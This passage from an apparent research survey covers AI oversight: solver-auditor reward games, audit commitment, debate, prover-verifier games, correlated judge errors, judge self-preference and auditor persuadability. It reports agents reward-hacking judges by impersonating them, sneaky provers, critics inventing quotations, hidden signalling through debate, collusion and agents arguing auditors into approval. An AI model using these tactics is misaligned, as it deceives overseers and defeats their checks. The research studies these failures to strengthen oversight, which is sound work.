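At the mixed equilibrium, each side gets the same expected reward whatever it does, so it has no incentive to stay there. In the first example, suppose the auditor challenges 50% of answers instead of 30%. Bad answers now lose the solver more reward than they gain, so it gives fewer of them. Once more than half of the answers are aligned, challenges lose the auditor more reward than they gain, so it challenges less often. When its rate falls below 30%, bad answers benefit the solver again and become more common, until auditing becomes worthwhile and the cycle restarts.

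The one-parameter generator and detector circled their solution in much the same way. Agarwal and colleagues cite proofs that a common family of learning rules cannot settle at this kind of equilibrium.

Rauhut and Junker saw such swings in simulations where players remembered everything they had experienced and chose the best response to it. Average rates of theft and inspection matched the theory's predictions, but both oscillated widely around them. Adding random noise to the decisions damped the oscillations and made punishment deter theft. The simulation came closest to the human results when noise made up about half of each decision.

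Trained models can also fall far short of the best response. Agarwal and colleagues saw this in a solver trained without an auditor, which earned 1 point for a correct program, 0.1 for declining and nothing for a wrong program. It ended up declining 97.5% of validation problems and solving 1.5%, for an average of about 0.11 points per problem. An agent that attempted every problem and solved only 20% would have averaged 0.2.

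The likely cause is the same one that led to empty answers under heavy monitor penalties. When every attempt at a problem fails, declining to answer scores above the group's average. The agent can then start declining problems it could have solved.

### Changing the rewards during training

Agarwal and colleagues therefore add an outer *controller* that tries different rewards and measures the results, instead of calculating the equilibrium and setting the rewards from it. The controller chooses among eight reward tables, each listing the solver's and the auditor's rewards for every outcome. Some tables encourage the solver to decline, for example, while others reward the auditor more for catching errors or penalize missed errors more heavily.

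In each of 80 rounds, the controller picks a table, and the solver trains for 75 steps while the auditor stays fixed. The auditor then trains for 75 steps on the updated solver's programs. Finally, the researchers test both models on problems left out of training and score the outcomes by their value to the principal, which is highest for a correct program and lowest for a silent failure.

For each table, the controller keeps an average score that gives more weight to recent rounds. It adds a random amount to each average, larger for tables it hasn't used much lately, and picks the table with the highest total. This method, *Thompson sampling*, favours tables that have done well but keeps trying the others. The rewards must change slowly, because the controller can't judge a table until the two models have adapted to it. In single runs with about the same amount of training, 40 long rounds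 gave better results than 80, and 160 short ones gave worse results.

### The coding experiment

Both models started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained on 3,609 programming problems. For each problem, the solver wrote a program or declined. The auditor read the problem and the program, then either wrote one test that a correct program should pass and the solver's program should fail, or declined to challenge it. Running the program on the benchmark's own tests showed whether it was correct.

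The researchers compared the controller with two fixed reward tables and with a solver trained alone. They used 200 validation problems with eight responses each and measured the share of all responses that were wrong programs, counting responses in which the solver declined in the total.

| Training | Wrong programs at the end |
|---|---|
| Controller changes the rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
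| Fixed binary rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The starting figure was 61.9%, so the controller's run cut wrong programs by more than half while the others barely changed.

With the default rewards, the auditor almost stopped challenging programs, declining to challenge 99.7% of them in a check partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues say this is what the theory predicts, because an auditor loses its incentive to check once the solver improves. But about 60% of the responses to validation problems were still wrong programs at the end of training, so the auditor had many errors left to catch, unless the solver did much better on the training problems.

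The difficulty of writing a good test may have mattered more. The auditor never lost points by declining, but it lost 1 point for a test that wrongly failed a correct program, 0.15 for a test that missed a real fault, and 2 for badly formed output. Under these rewards, an auditor that writes poor tests does best by declining, however many programs are wrong.

Once the auditor stopped flagging wrong programs, the solver gained nothing by declining a problem. It earned 1 point for a correct program, 0.1 for declining, 0.1 for a wrong program that the auditor missed and −1 for one that the auditor caught. If the auditor catches half of the wrong programs, attempting a problem has a higher expected reward than declining only when the solver has more than a 38% chance of success. If the auditor catches none, attempting is better at any chance above zero.

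### How far the result reaches

Most of the improvement came from declining more problems rather than writing better programs. When the researchers prevented the finished solver from declining, it failed on 58% of all validation problems, not far below the original 61.9%, and on 86% of those it would normally have declined. These figures imply that the solver normally declined about a third of the problems, and that its choice of which to decline was useful, since it would have solved only about one in seven of them.

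Results were mixed on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of more recent contest problems. The solver wrote wrong programs for 56.75% of 400 problems, compared with 84.0% for the solver trained with fixed binary rewards. When it attempted a problem, it was right more often than the others. But it solved fewer problems overall than the binary-reward solver. The principal's value was also lower than with the binary-reward solver, the solver trained alone or the untrained model.

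Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lower value to the solver declining more often on problems of a different difficulty, and suggest recalibrating the values for the new problems. That may not fully explain it, because the solver would have failed on 99% of the LiveCodeBench problems it declined, and declining is worth more to the principal than an error the auditor misses. The auditor may also have caught fewer errors on the new problems.

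The experiment gives only weak evidence that the controller learned which rewards work best. Over 80 rounds, it used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times, close to an even rotation. At the end, its estimates for the best and worst tables differed by less than 0.02, while the random amounts it added typically exceeded 0.3. The default table ranked third of the eight even though it failed when used alone. A table's value evidently depends on what the models have already learned, and a mixture of tables may work even if one of them fails alone. The main comparison did not include a random rotation or a fixed version of the harsher tables, either of which might have done as well.

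The size of the effect is also uncertain because the researchers trained each main system only once. Both models were small by current standards. A run with a 3-billion-parameter auditor also reached a positive value for the principal, 0.17. That is encouraging for cases where the overseer is weaker than the agent, but this too was a single run.

The benchmark's tests also gave both models reliable feedback on every program during training, so training would not keep rewarding either model for a shared mistake unless the tests missed it too. Many other tasks lack such tests. In legal research or strategic advice, for example, the developer would need a judge to assess the solver's answers, and the solver might learn to exploit the judge's errors.

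The researchers also paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training. Later solvers generally did better with every auditor. Auditors improved quickly until about round 22 and then stopped improving. The final solver produced more value with the auditor from round 22 (0.286) than with the final auditor (0.213). The solver may have begun to adapt to its partner's weaknesses, but each figure comes from only 400 responses, so the difference could be chance. Pairs from the same stage averaged 0.173, compared with 0.165 for all pairs, so the gains did not depend on one particular partnership.

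### Committing to an audit policy

In the inspection game, some cheating must continue because the inspector stops checking when there is too little to find. An authority can avoid this by committing to a rate of inspection and keeping to it even when inspections find nothing. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses such commitments for cases like welfare benefits, where applicants may misstate their circumstances. The authority announces how likely it is to audit each kind of claim, and applicants respond. In the model, applicants with several equally good responses choose the one that is worst for the authority.

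In one of their examples, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. Each audit costs the principal 1, and a false claim to the higher payment brings a penalty of 4. If the principal audits a share p of the higher claims, a false claim earns

2 − 4p

on average, while an honest claim to the lower payment earns 1. Lying stops paying once p exceeds 25%. Just above that rate, everyone is honest and the principal gains about 1.88 per applicant. At exactly 25%, applicants who qualify for the lower payment are indifferent, so in the worst case they all lie, and the principal gains only 0.25.

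No audit rate is exactly optimal, because the principal can always save a little by moving closer to 25% but must never reach it. Das and colleagues therefore give a fast method for finding an almost optimal policy. They also show that the same structure holds with many kinds of claim. Applicants whose honest payment exceeds the best return from lying tell the truth, and those below that level lie.

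Commitment also removes the paradox of penalties. In the solver-auditor example, a fixed 31% audit rate makes every bad answer a losing choice, so a solver that responds perfectly gives only aligned answers. If the reward gap doubles, a 16% rate is enough, so the heavier penalty saves money without increasing silent failures. Das and colleagues prove that in their model, higher penalties and cheaper audits never hurt the principal. Under their assumptions, adjusting the audit rates after seeing what people claim brings no further advantage.

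The drawback of commitment is that the principal must keep running audits that find nothing. At a rate of 31%, the auditor in the example loses about 0.25 points per answer, and an auditor that learned from its own rewards would stop auditing. A company that sees a year of clean audits will also be tempted to cut the audit budget, but the commitment deters misbehaviour only while the company keeps it.

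An AI developer can make this kind of commitment more easily than a tax office can. A simple program can select answers at random and send them for inspection, whether or not the auditor expects to find anything. Fixing the audit rate also removes one cause of the cycling.

But this controls only how often the auditor looks, not how carefully. In the coding experiment, the auditor received every program the solver wrote but could decline to challenge it. An auditor required to write a test could write a useless one. The solver must also be penalized often enough during training to learn from it.

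### Hidden reviews of the auditor

Agarwal and colleagues propose a design that commits to checking the auditor too. Every answer the auditor flags goes to a more expensive judge, such as a person. So does a random share of the unflagged answers, and neither model is told in advance which ones. If the judge finds an error in an unflagged answer, both the solver and the auditor can lose reward, so leaving answers unflagged does not protect the auditor from penalties. The paper analyses this design mathematically, while the coding experiment relied on executable tests.

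The reviews also let the principal estimate the number of silent failures. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers, and the judge reviews 5% of the other 900. If 9 of these 45 answers are wrong, each represents 20 unflagged answers, so the estimate is 180 silent failures. This estimate is rough because a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 100 to 300, and any mistakes the judge makes will also affect it.

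Random review alone does not ensure good behaviour. If the auditor flags nothing, the judge reviews a bad answer only 5% of the time. With Ω at 0.3 and a judge that makes no mistakes, the reward gap would have to exceed 6 to deter the solver. The developer still needs an auditor that flags bad answers more often than good ones.

Agarwal and colleagues compare hidden review with the economist David Rahman's finding that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. A developer could likewise plant known errors among the solver's answers. In the example with r_catch at 2, planting errors in 35% of the answers would make auditing worthwhile even if the solver's own work were perfect. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or the auditor could learn to catch only the planted kind.

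## Debate: a critic trained to expose the agent to a weaker judge

When a task lacks the reliable tests that Agarwal and colleagues used, the only available judge may be less capable than the agent. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training a second AI to find faults in the agent's answer, so that the judge only has to decide which side has the better argument.

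### A judge that compares arguments

In the debate game, two AI systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system benefits from exposing the other's errors.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller may not have thought about passports, but can judge that last point.

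The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honest answers win, and training to win debates teaches honesty. Irving and colleagues think this assumption should be tested in each setting.

Debate could settle questions far too large for the judge to work through. Suppose an agent claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. It also has to give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to 170, so at least one must be wrong. The critic picks a half with a wrong count, and the agent has to split that one too. After about ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Starting from a million numbers would take about 20 splits.

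In theory, a judge that can do only short computations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE by judging a debate. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

In a small first test, the judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it. But the agents could only choose which pixels to reveal and could not lie about them, unlike a debater who argues in words.

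### A flaw that nobody can find

The main objection came from an experiment with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters may know the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that is known not to be prime but nobody has factored. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some X and none above X, so it must be prime. One of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard. The dishonest arguments in their physics debates were harder to distinguish from honest ones.

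Random checks help little when an argument is long. If 1 of its 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 of them at random will find the error 2% of the time. A dishonest debater can also claim that an honest argument of the same length must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a debate only if the argument is short enough to search for errors or still holds with a few of them.

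### Replies from theory

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents forms of debate in which an honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. But the agent must write out its entire argument. For a large program, it would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

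*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the critic's task instead. The agent splits its claim into smaller ones, and the critic only estimates how likely each is to be true. The agent then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find the flaw, the agent can't show that any estimate is wrong, so on average it doesn't win. The critic needs about as much computation as the agent.

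This method also rejects some correct arguments because it requires them to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not overturn the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps that must all be true. If the critic gives each step a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. But if a conclusion has five independent pieces of evidence and needs only three to be sound, it is about 99% likely whether each piece has a 90% or an 89% chance of being sound. If the agent can't find a stable argument for a true claim, it loses the debate, which makes the method less useful but not less safe. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

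A small training experiment did not confirm the theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two language models to play this game on reading comprehension questions. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative debates. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and how models learn, rather than to scale alone. However, they used models with only 1 billion parameters and trained them for at most 100 rounds, so larger models might do better.

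*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that, even when the verdict is correct, an agent can win with many slightly different sets of statements and can choose among them to convey information about a matter outside the debate. Each variation can be too small to affect the verdict, but the information adds up over many rounds.

### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

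*Prover-verifier games* are an earlier and simpler form of this training, in which a small model checks a larger model's work without a critic. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil and colleagues, 2021) introduced them and tested them on toy problems. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) then applied them to language models that solve school maths problems.

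One large model, the prover, earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In each round, the researchers use the known answers to train a new verifier on solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds, then train the prover against it. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

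Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model solely to get the right answer. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution made more mistakes and took longer on its solutions than on the original model's. The helpful prover's final solutions were as easy to check as the original model's. It was substantially more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the model trained only on correctness, and researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

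The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack them. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size. The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler, such as a single wrong step in turning a word problem into an equation. People became worse at spotting them, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

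Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and later verifiers did not become more robust when the two were the same size. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, using a more capable overseer could sometimes backfire because it is more like the agent.

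### Training the critic alongside the agent

Prover-verifier training needs problems with known answers, but debate is meant for tasks without them, so the reward has to come from the judge's verdict. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters this way in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, but their debaters had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time.

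In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose its own answer. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The agent was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge could solve about 67% of them, and the agent started slightly below that but soon passed it.

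For each problem, the agent writes a solution and a critic argues against it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the agent, the agent's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The same model plays both agent and critic and learns from both roles. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

They tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Let a be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, b the wrong ones it accepts, c the correct ones it rejects and d the wrong ones it rejects. Then

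correlation = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d))

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 65 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Later it accepts all 70 correct solutions and 28 of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 72%, but the correlation between its verdicts and whether the solutions are correct falls from 0.63 to 0.22.

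When the agent trained against the judge without a critic, this correlation fell steadily. The agent's reward kept rising, while its accuracy peaked and then declined. The agent learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

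With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The agent's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training instead of declining, and its peak was slightly higher.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers:

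(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain is only about 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training. The table overstates how well the judge without a critic would do in practice, since the researchers used the true answers to find its peak.

The results come from three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with the true answers. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but say this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

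Slower training may also explain part of the stability. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the agent to write solutions. These differences could delay hacking, but they don't explain the higher peak as easily. The critic and agent showed no clear cycling. When the researchers paired critics and agents from nearby stages of training, the critic appeared to stop improving after about a quarter of training and the agent after about 40%.

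The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The agent hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic helped. Letting the agent answer the critic helped more, bringing its accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and a critic. In preliminary tests with the stronger judge, this extra turn had shown no benefit.

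### When the critic hacks the judge

In early experiments with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. The agent's accuracy then collapsed, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post with the same title as the paper. This is probably because a judge that rejects nearly everything gives the agent little to learn from.

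The critic also has an advantage because it moves second. It can tailor its critique to the solution, while the agent must write a solution that will withstand any critique. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

Critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning. Training was stable at all three limits, with similar peak accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. A short limit, though, may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error well enough for the judge to understand.

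The limits did not make the critic honest. Under the standard instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Some critiques identified steps the agent had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem. Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the agent of misreading the question.

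Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic, comparing the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer. Users will see only the agent's first answer, so the critic serves its purpose as long as that answer improves. But they also describe many of the critic's arguments as silly attempts to sway the judge, and worry that restricting these arguments could also suppress useful criticism.

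In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the critic using true answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, untrained critics did no better than no critic. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) reached a different result by selecting among many sampled answers and critiques instead of training the models. On programming problems, choosing the answers the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding an untrained critic prevented this. Selecting stronger critiques brought no clear further gain. The study covered only 28 main questions, and selection, unlike training, can't teach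 an agent a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that an untrained critic reliably helped only when it was better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong. The judge also had to check the critic's claims rather than simply repeat them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by the same researchers, adds that the judge must be above a certain level of ability.

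### Outside mathematics

Kenton and colleagues tested debate training only on mathematics problems with definite answers. A critic can point to a wrong step in a calculation, but a dispute about the quality of an essay or a research plan may have no such step, and a persuasive argument could be much harder to distinguish from a sound one. The study also measured only whether the final answer was correct, so an agent could score well despite faulty reasoning.

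Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested debate on less exact questions by asking 369 people to judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The effects of individual tricks were too uncertain to establish.

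This result may overstate the problem. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They also left the opponent's statements unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick. A trained critic might learn to point out such tricks, or might learn to use them itself, as the critics in the mathematics experiments did.

To test debate training on such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger AI judge, kept out of training, in place of the true answers. They also warn that debate works only if both sides try to win. Two models that already share a harmful goal could cooperate to fool the judge, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton want debate training to start before models would collude.

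## Auditors that share the agent's errors or accept its explanations

In most of the experiments so far, oversight weakened because the agent learned from the overseer's verdicts. Oversight can also weaken when neither system is learning, if the overseer makes the same mistakes as the agent or notices a mistake but accepts the agent's explanation for it.

### What a second overseer adds

A developer who distrusts one overseer can add another. Suppose each misses 20% of bad outputs. If their misses are independent, both overseers miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of bad outputs. If they miss exactly the same outputs, the joint figure is still 20% and the second overseer adds nothing. For two overseers with the same miss rate m and a correlation ρ between their misses,

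joint miss rate = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. If the misses in this example were equally correlated, the joint miss rate would be 7.4%, nearly twice the rate for independent misses.

Adding more judges soon stops helping. If n judges are all equally correlated, their average verdict carries as much information as

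n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With ρ at 0.21, ten judges are worth about 3.5, which matches the estimate that Hossain and colleagues give, and a hundred are worth only 4.6. In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. They suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share.

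A different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster judges called "decision models". The two kinds made correlated errors, and using them in sequence brought only small gains. Some of the shared errors may come from the human labels, since raters disagreed with one another and followed unwritten conventions. Wong and colleagues' cheating programs also got past monitors that had played no part in training, which likewise suggests that switching judges may not help much.

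### Judges that favour similar models

An overseer can share errors with the agent as well as with other overseers. To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had to separate shared errors from shared success. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. Their measure, CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

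similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, given the probabilities they assign to each option. Chance agreement is the probability that they would choose the same option if they were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each 80% accurate on questions with five options, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4, or 65%. If they agree 79% of the time, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.4.

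Nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, because more accurate models also resembled the judges more. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%.

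A judge can show this favouritism even without a preference for a familiar style. If it has no answer key, it has to rely on its own judgement of what is correct, so it will tend to accept a mistake that it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The rate was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

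The random baseline probably exaggerates how specific shared errors are to AI models, because some wrong options mislead people too. Mistakes in the answer key would also make two correct models look as if they shared an error. But if the agent and the overseer would both choose the same wrong option, the overseer will miss the error, whatever makes them choose it.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and accepts any answer that matches its own. A weaker agent gets 60 of those 80 right and the other 40 questions wrong. On 12 of the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, the agent makes the same mistake, so the judge gives it 72 instead of 60. A stronger agent gets all 80 right, plus 10 that the judge gets wrong. If it makes the same mistake as the judge on 6 of the remaining 10, the judge gives it 86 instead of 90. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real judges, which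 overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models, grouped by accuracy, and found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and it was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The evidence covers multiple-choice questions and models released by early 2025, and it shows only a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable.

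Oversight can improve even as overseers' errors become more similar, because more capable overseers also make fewer errors. In an invented example, two overseers that each miss 20% of bad outputs, with a correlation of 0.2 between their misses, jointly miss 7.2%. Two more capable overseers that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, jointly miss 5.5%. The second pair misses less, but adding its second overseer lowers the miss rate by only 4.5 percentage points, compared with 12.8 for the first pair.

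### Do models favour their own answers?

The agent and the overseer are most alike when they are the same model, as with OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer. Many studies have found that judges score their own answers higher than other models' answers. But a good model's answers may deserve the higher scores, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality.

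*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem with measuring a judge's bias towards its own answers. Researchers often count the times a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is worse. But the model has already failed on these questions, so it may also be bad at judging them. The paper therefore replaces the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge chooses that answer just as often, the cause is difficulty judging the question rather than bias towards itself.

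On a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being the better answer. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only 19 percentage points were self-preference. For the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, the same subtraction reduced the figure from 54% to 3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, controlling for how models rate other models' wrong answers accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was largest in some of the bigger models, although the result for Qwen2.5-72B on this test rests on only 50 questions. Results were similar when the other model's answer contained the same mistake, so shared errors may not explain all of the remaining self-preference.

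Other recent results disagree about how strongly judges favour their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), significant self-preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for quality and for two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that each of eight medical judges ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. Comparing rankings of the same answer controls for quality but not for shared errors, because a model that has learned a false medical claim may both write it and approve it. Using a different model from the agent's as the judge may not be enough either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, including one that adjusted for quality.

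How the developer presents the work can matter more than who wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate how risky or correct an action was, presenting the same action either in a new conversation as something to review or as the model's own earlier turn. Models often rated the action more favourably when it appeared as their own turn. In one test on code, the AUC for separating working programs from broken ones was 0.99 in a new conversation and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the program in a single turn.

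Merely telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, and neither did more reasoning. A developer could easily miss the problem, because the AUC stayed at 0.99 when the monitor rated another model's programs in the same format. A simple remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. Khullar and colleagues tested mostly short tasks, so the effect in long agent sessions is less certain.

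### When the agent answers back

An auditor that spots a problem may still reverse its judgment when the agent replies. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions. After a model answered, the researchers showed it an opposing answer from another model, either as a user's follow-up or side by side with the original for a neutral comparison. The original answer was correct in about half of the cases. The table gives averages over the eight models.

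| How the opposing answer appears | Model abandons a correct answer | Model corrects a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the original | 31% | 56% |
| As a follow-up with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| As a follow-up that only asserts the answer | 76% | 93% |

Replies corrected more errors than they caused, and side-by-side comparisons did so by the widest margin. Replies that only stated an answer, such as "The answer should be C", changed the most answers but were among the least useful.

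Whether an auditor should consider the agent's replies depends on how often its first verdict is right. If an auditor raised 100 objections, 80 of them sound, and responded to the agent's replies as these models responded to full reasoning, it would drop 36 sound objections and 13 mistaken ones. In a side-by-side comparison, it would drop 25 sound ones and 11 mistaken ones. For an auditor this accurate, considering the replies does more harm than good in either format, though the side-by-side comparison does less harm.

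AI reviewers of scientific papers have shown similar weaknesses in experiments. Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewerToo*, had an AI "author" reply to AI reviewers and then compared the reviewers' recommendations with a conference's decisions. In all six comparisons, the reply lowered the reviewers' F1 score, a 0-to-100 measure of accuracy, by 5 to 10 points. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, also found that AI reviewers were swayed by confident replies that contained no evidence.

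Seeing another system's work can also help an auditor. In *DeepFact* (2026), AI agents checked factual claims separately, and then each chose between its own verdict and another agent's. This improved accuracy whether the stronger agent audited the weaker one or the weaker audited the stronger, apparently because each had found evidence that the other lacked.

An auditor that never changed its judgments could not correct its own mistakes, but no agreed standard exists for how persuadable an auditor should be. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studied models as legal judges, does not name a correct level. It did find that the order of the parties and their arguments affected the verdicts, which is a clear fault because the order has no legal relevance.

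### A test of audit capture

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a May 2026 post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan tested persuasion in a setting closer to a real audit. The experiment had 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules and disclosure of an AI model's weaknesses. In every case, the agent had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy. The auditor gave a private first verdict. In most versions, the agent then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict. A separate scorer checked whether the reply contained new evidence.

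In one case, an agent wanted to certify a model for release whose overall score passed the threshold but which performed worse for small businesses. Under the policy, such a weakness counted against the model unless the agent had disclosed it or an approved remedy covered it. The auditor objected, and the agent conceded that the record did not settle the matter but argued that certification was reasonable with disclosure and follow-up tests. The auditor's objection then became a caveat attached to an approval.

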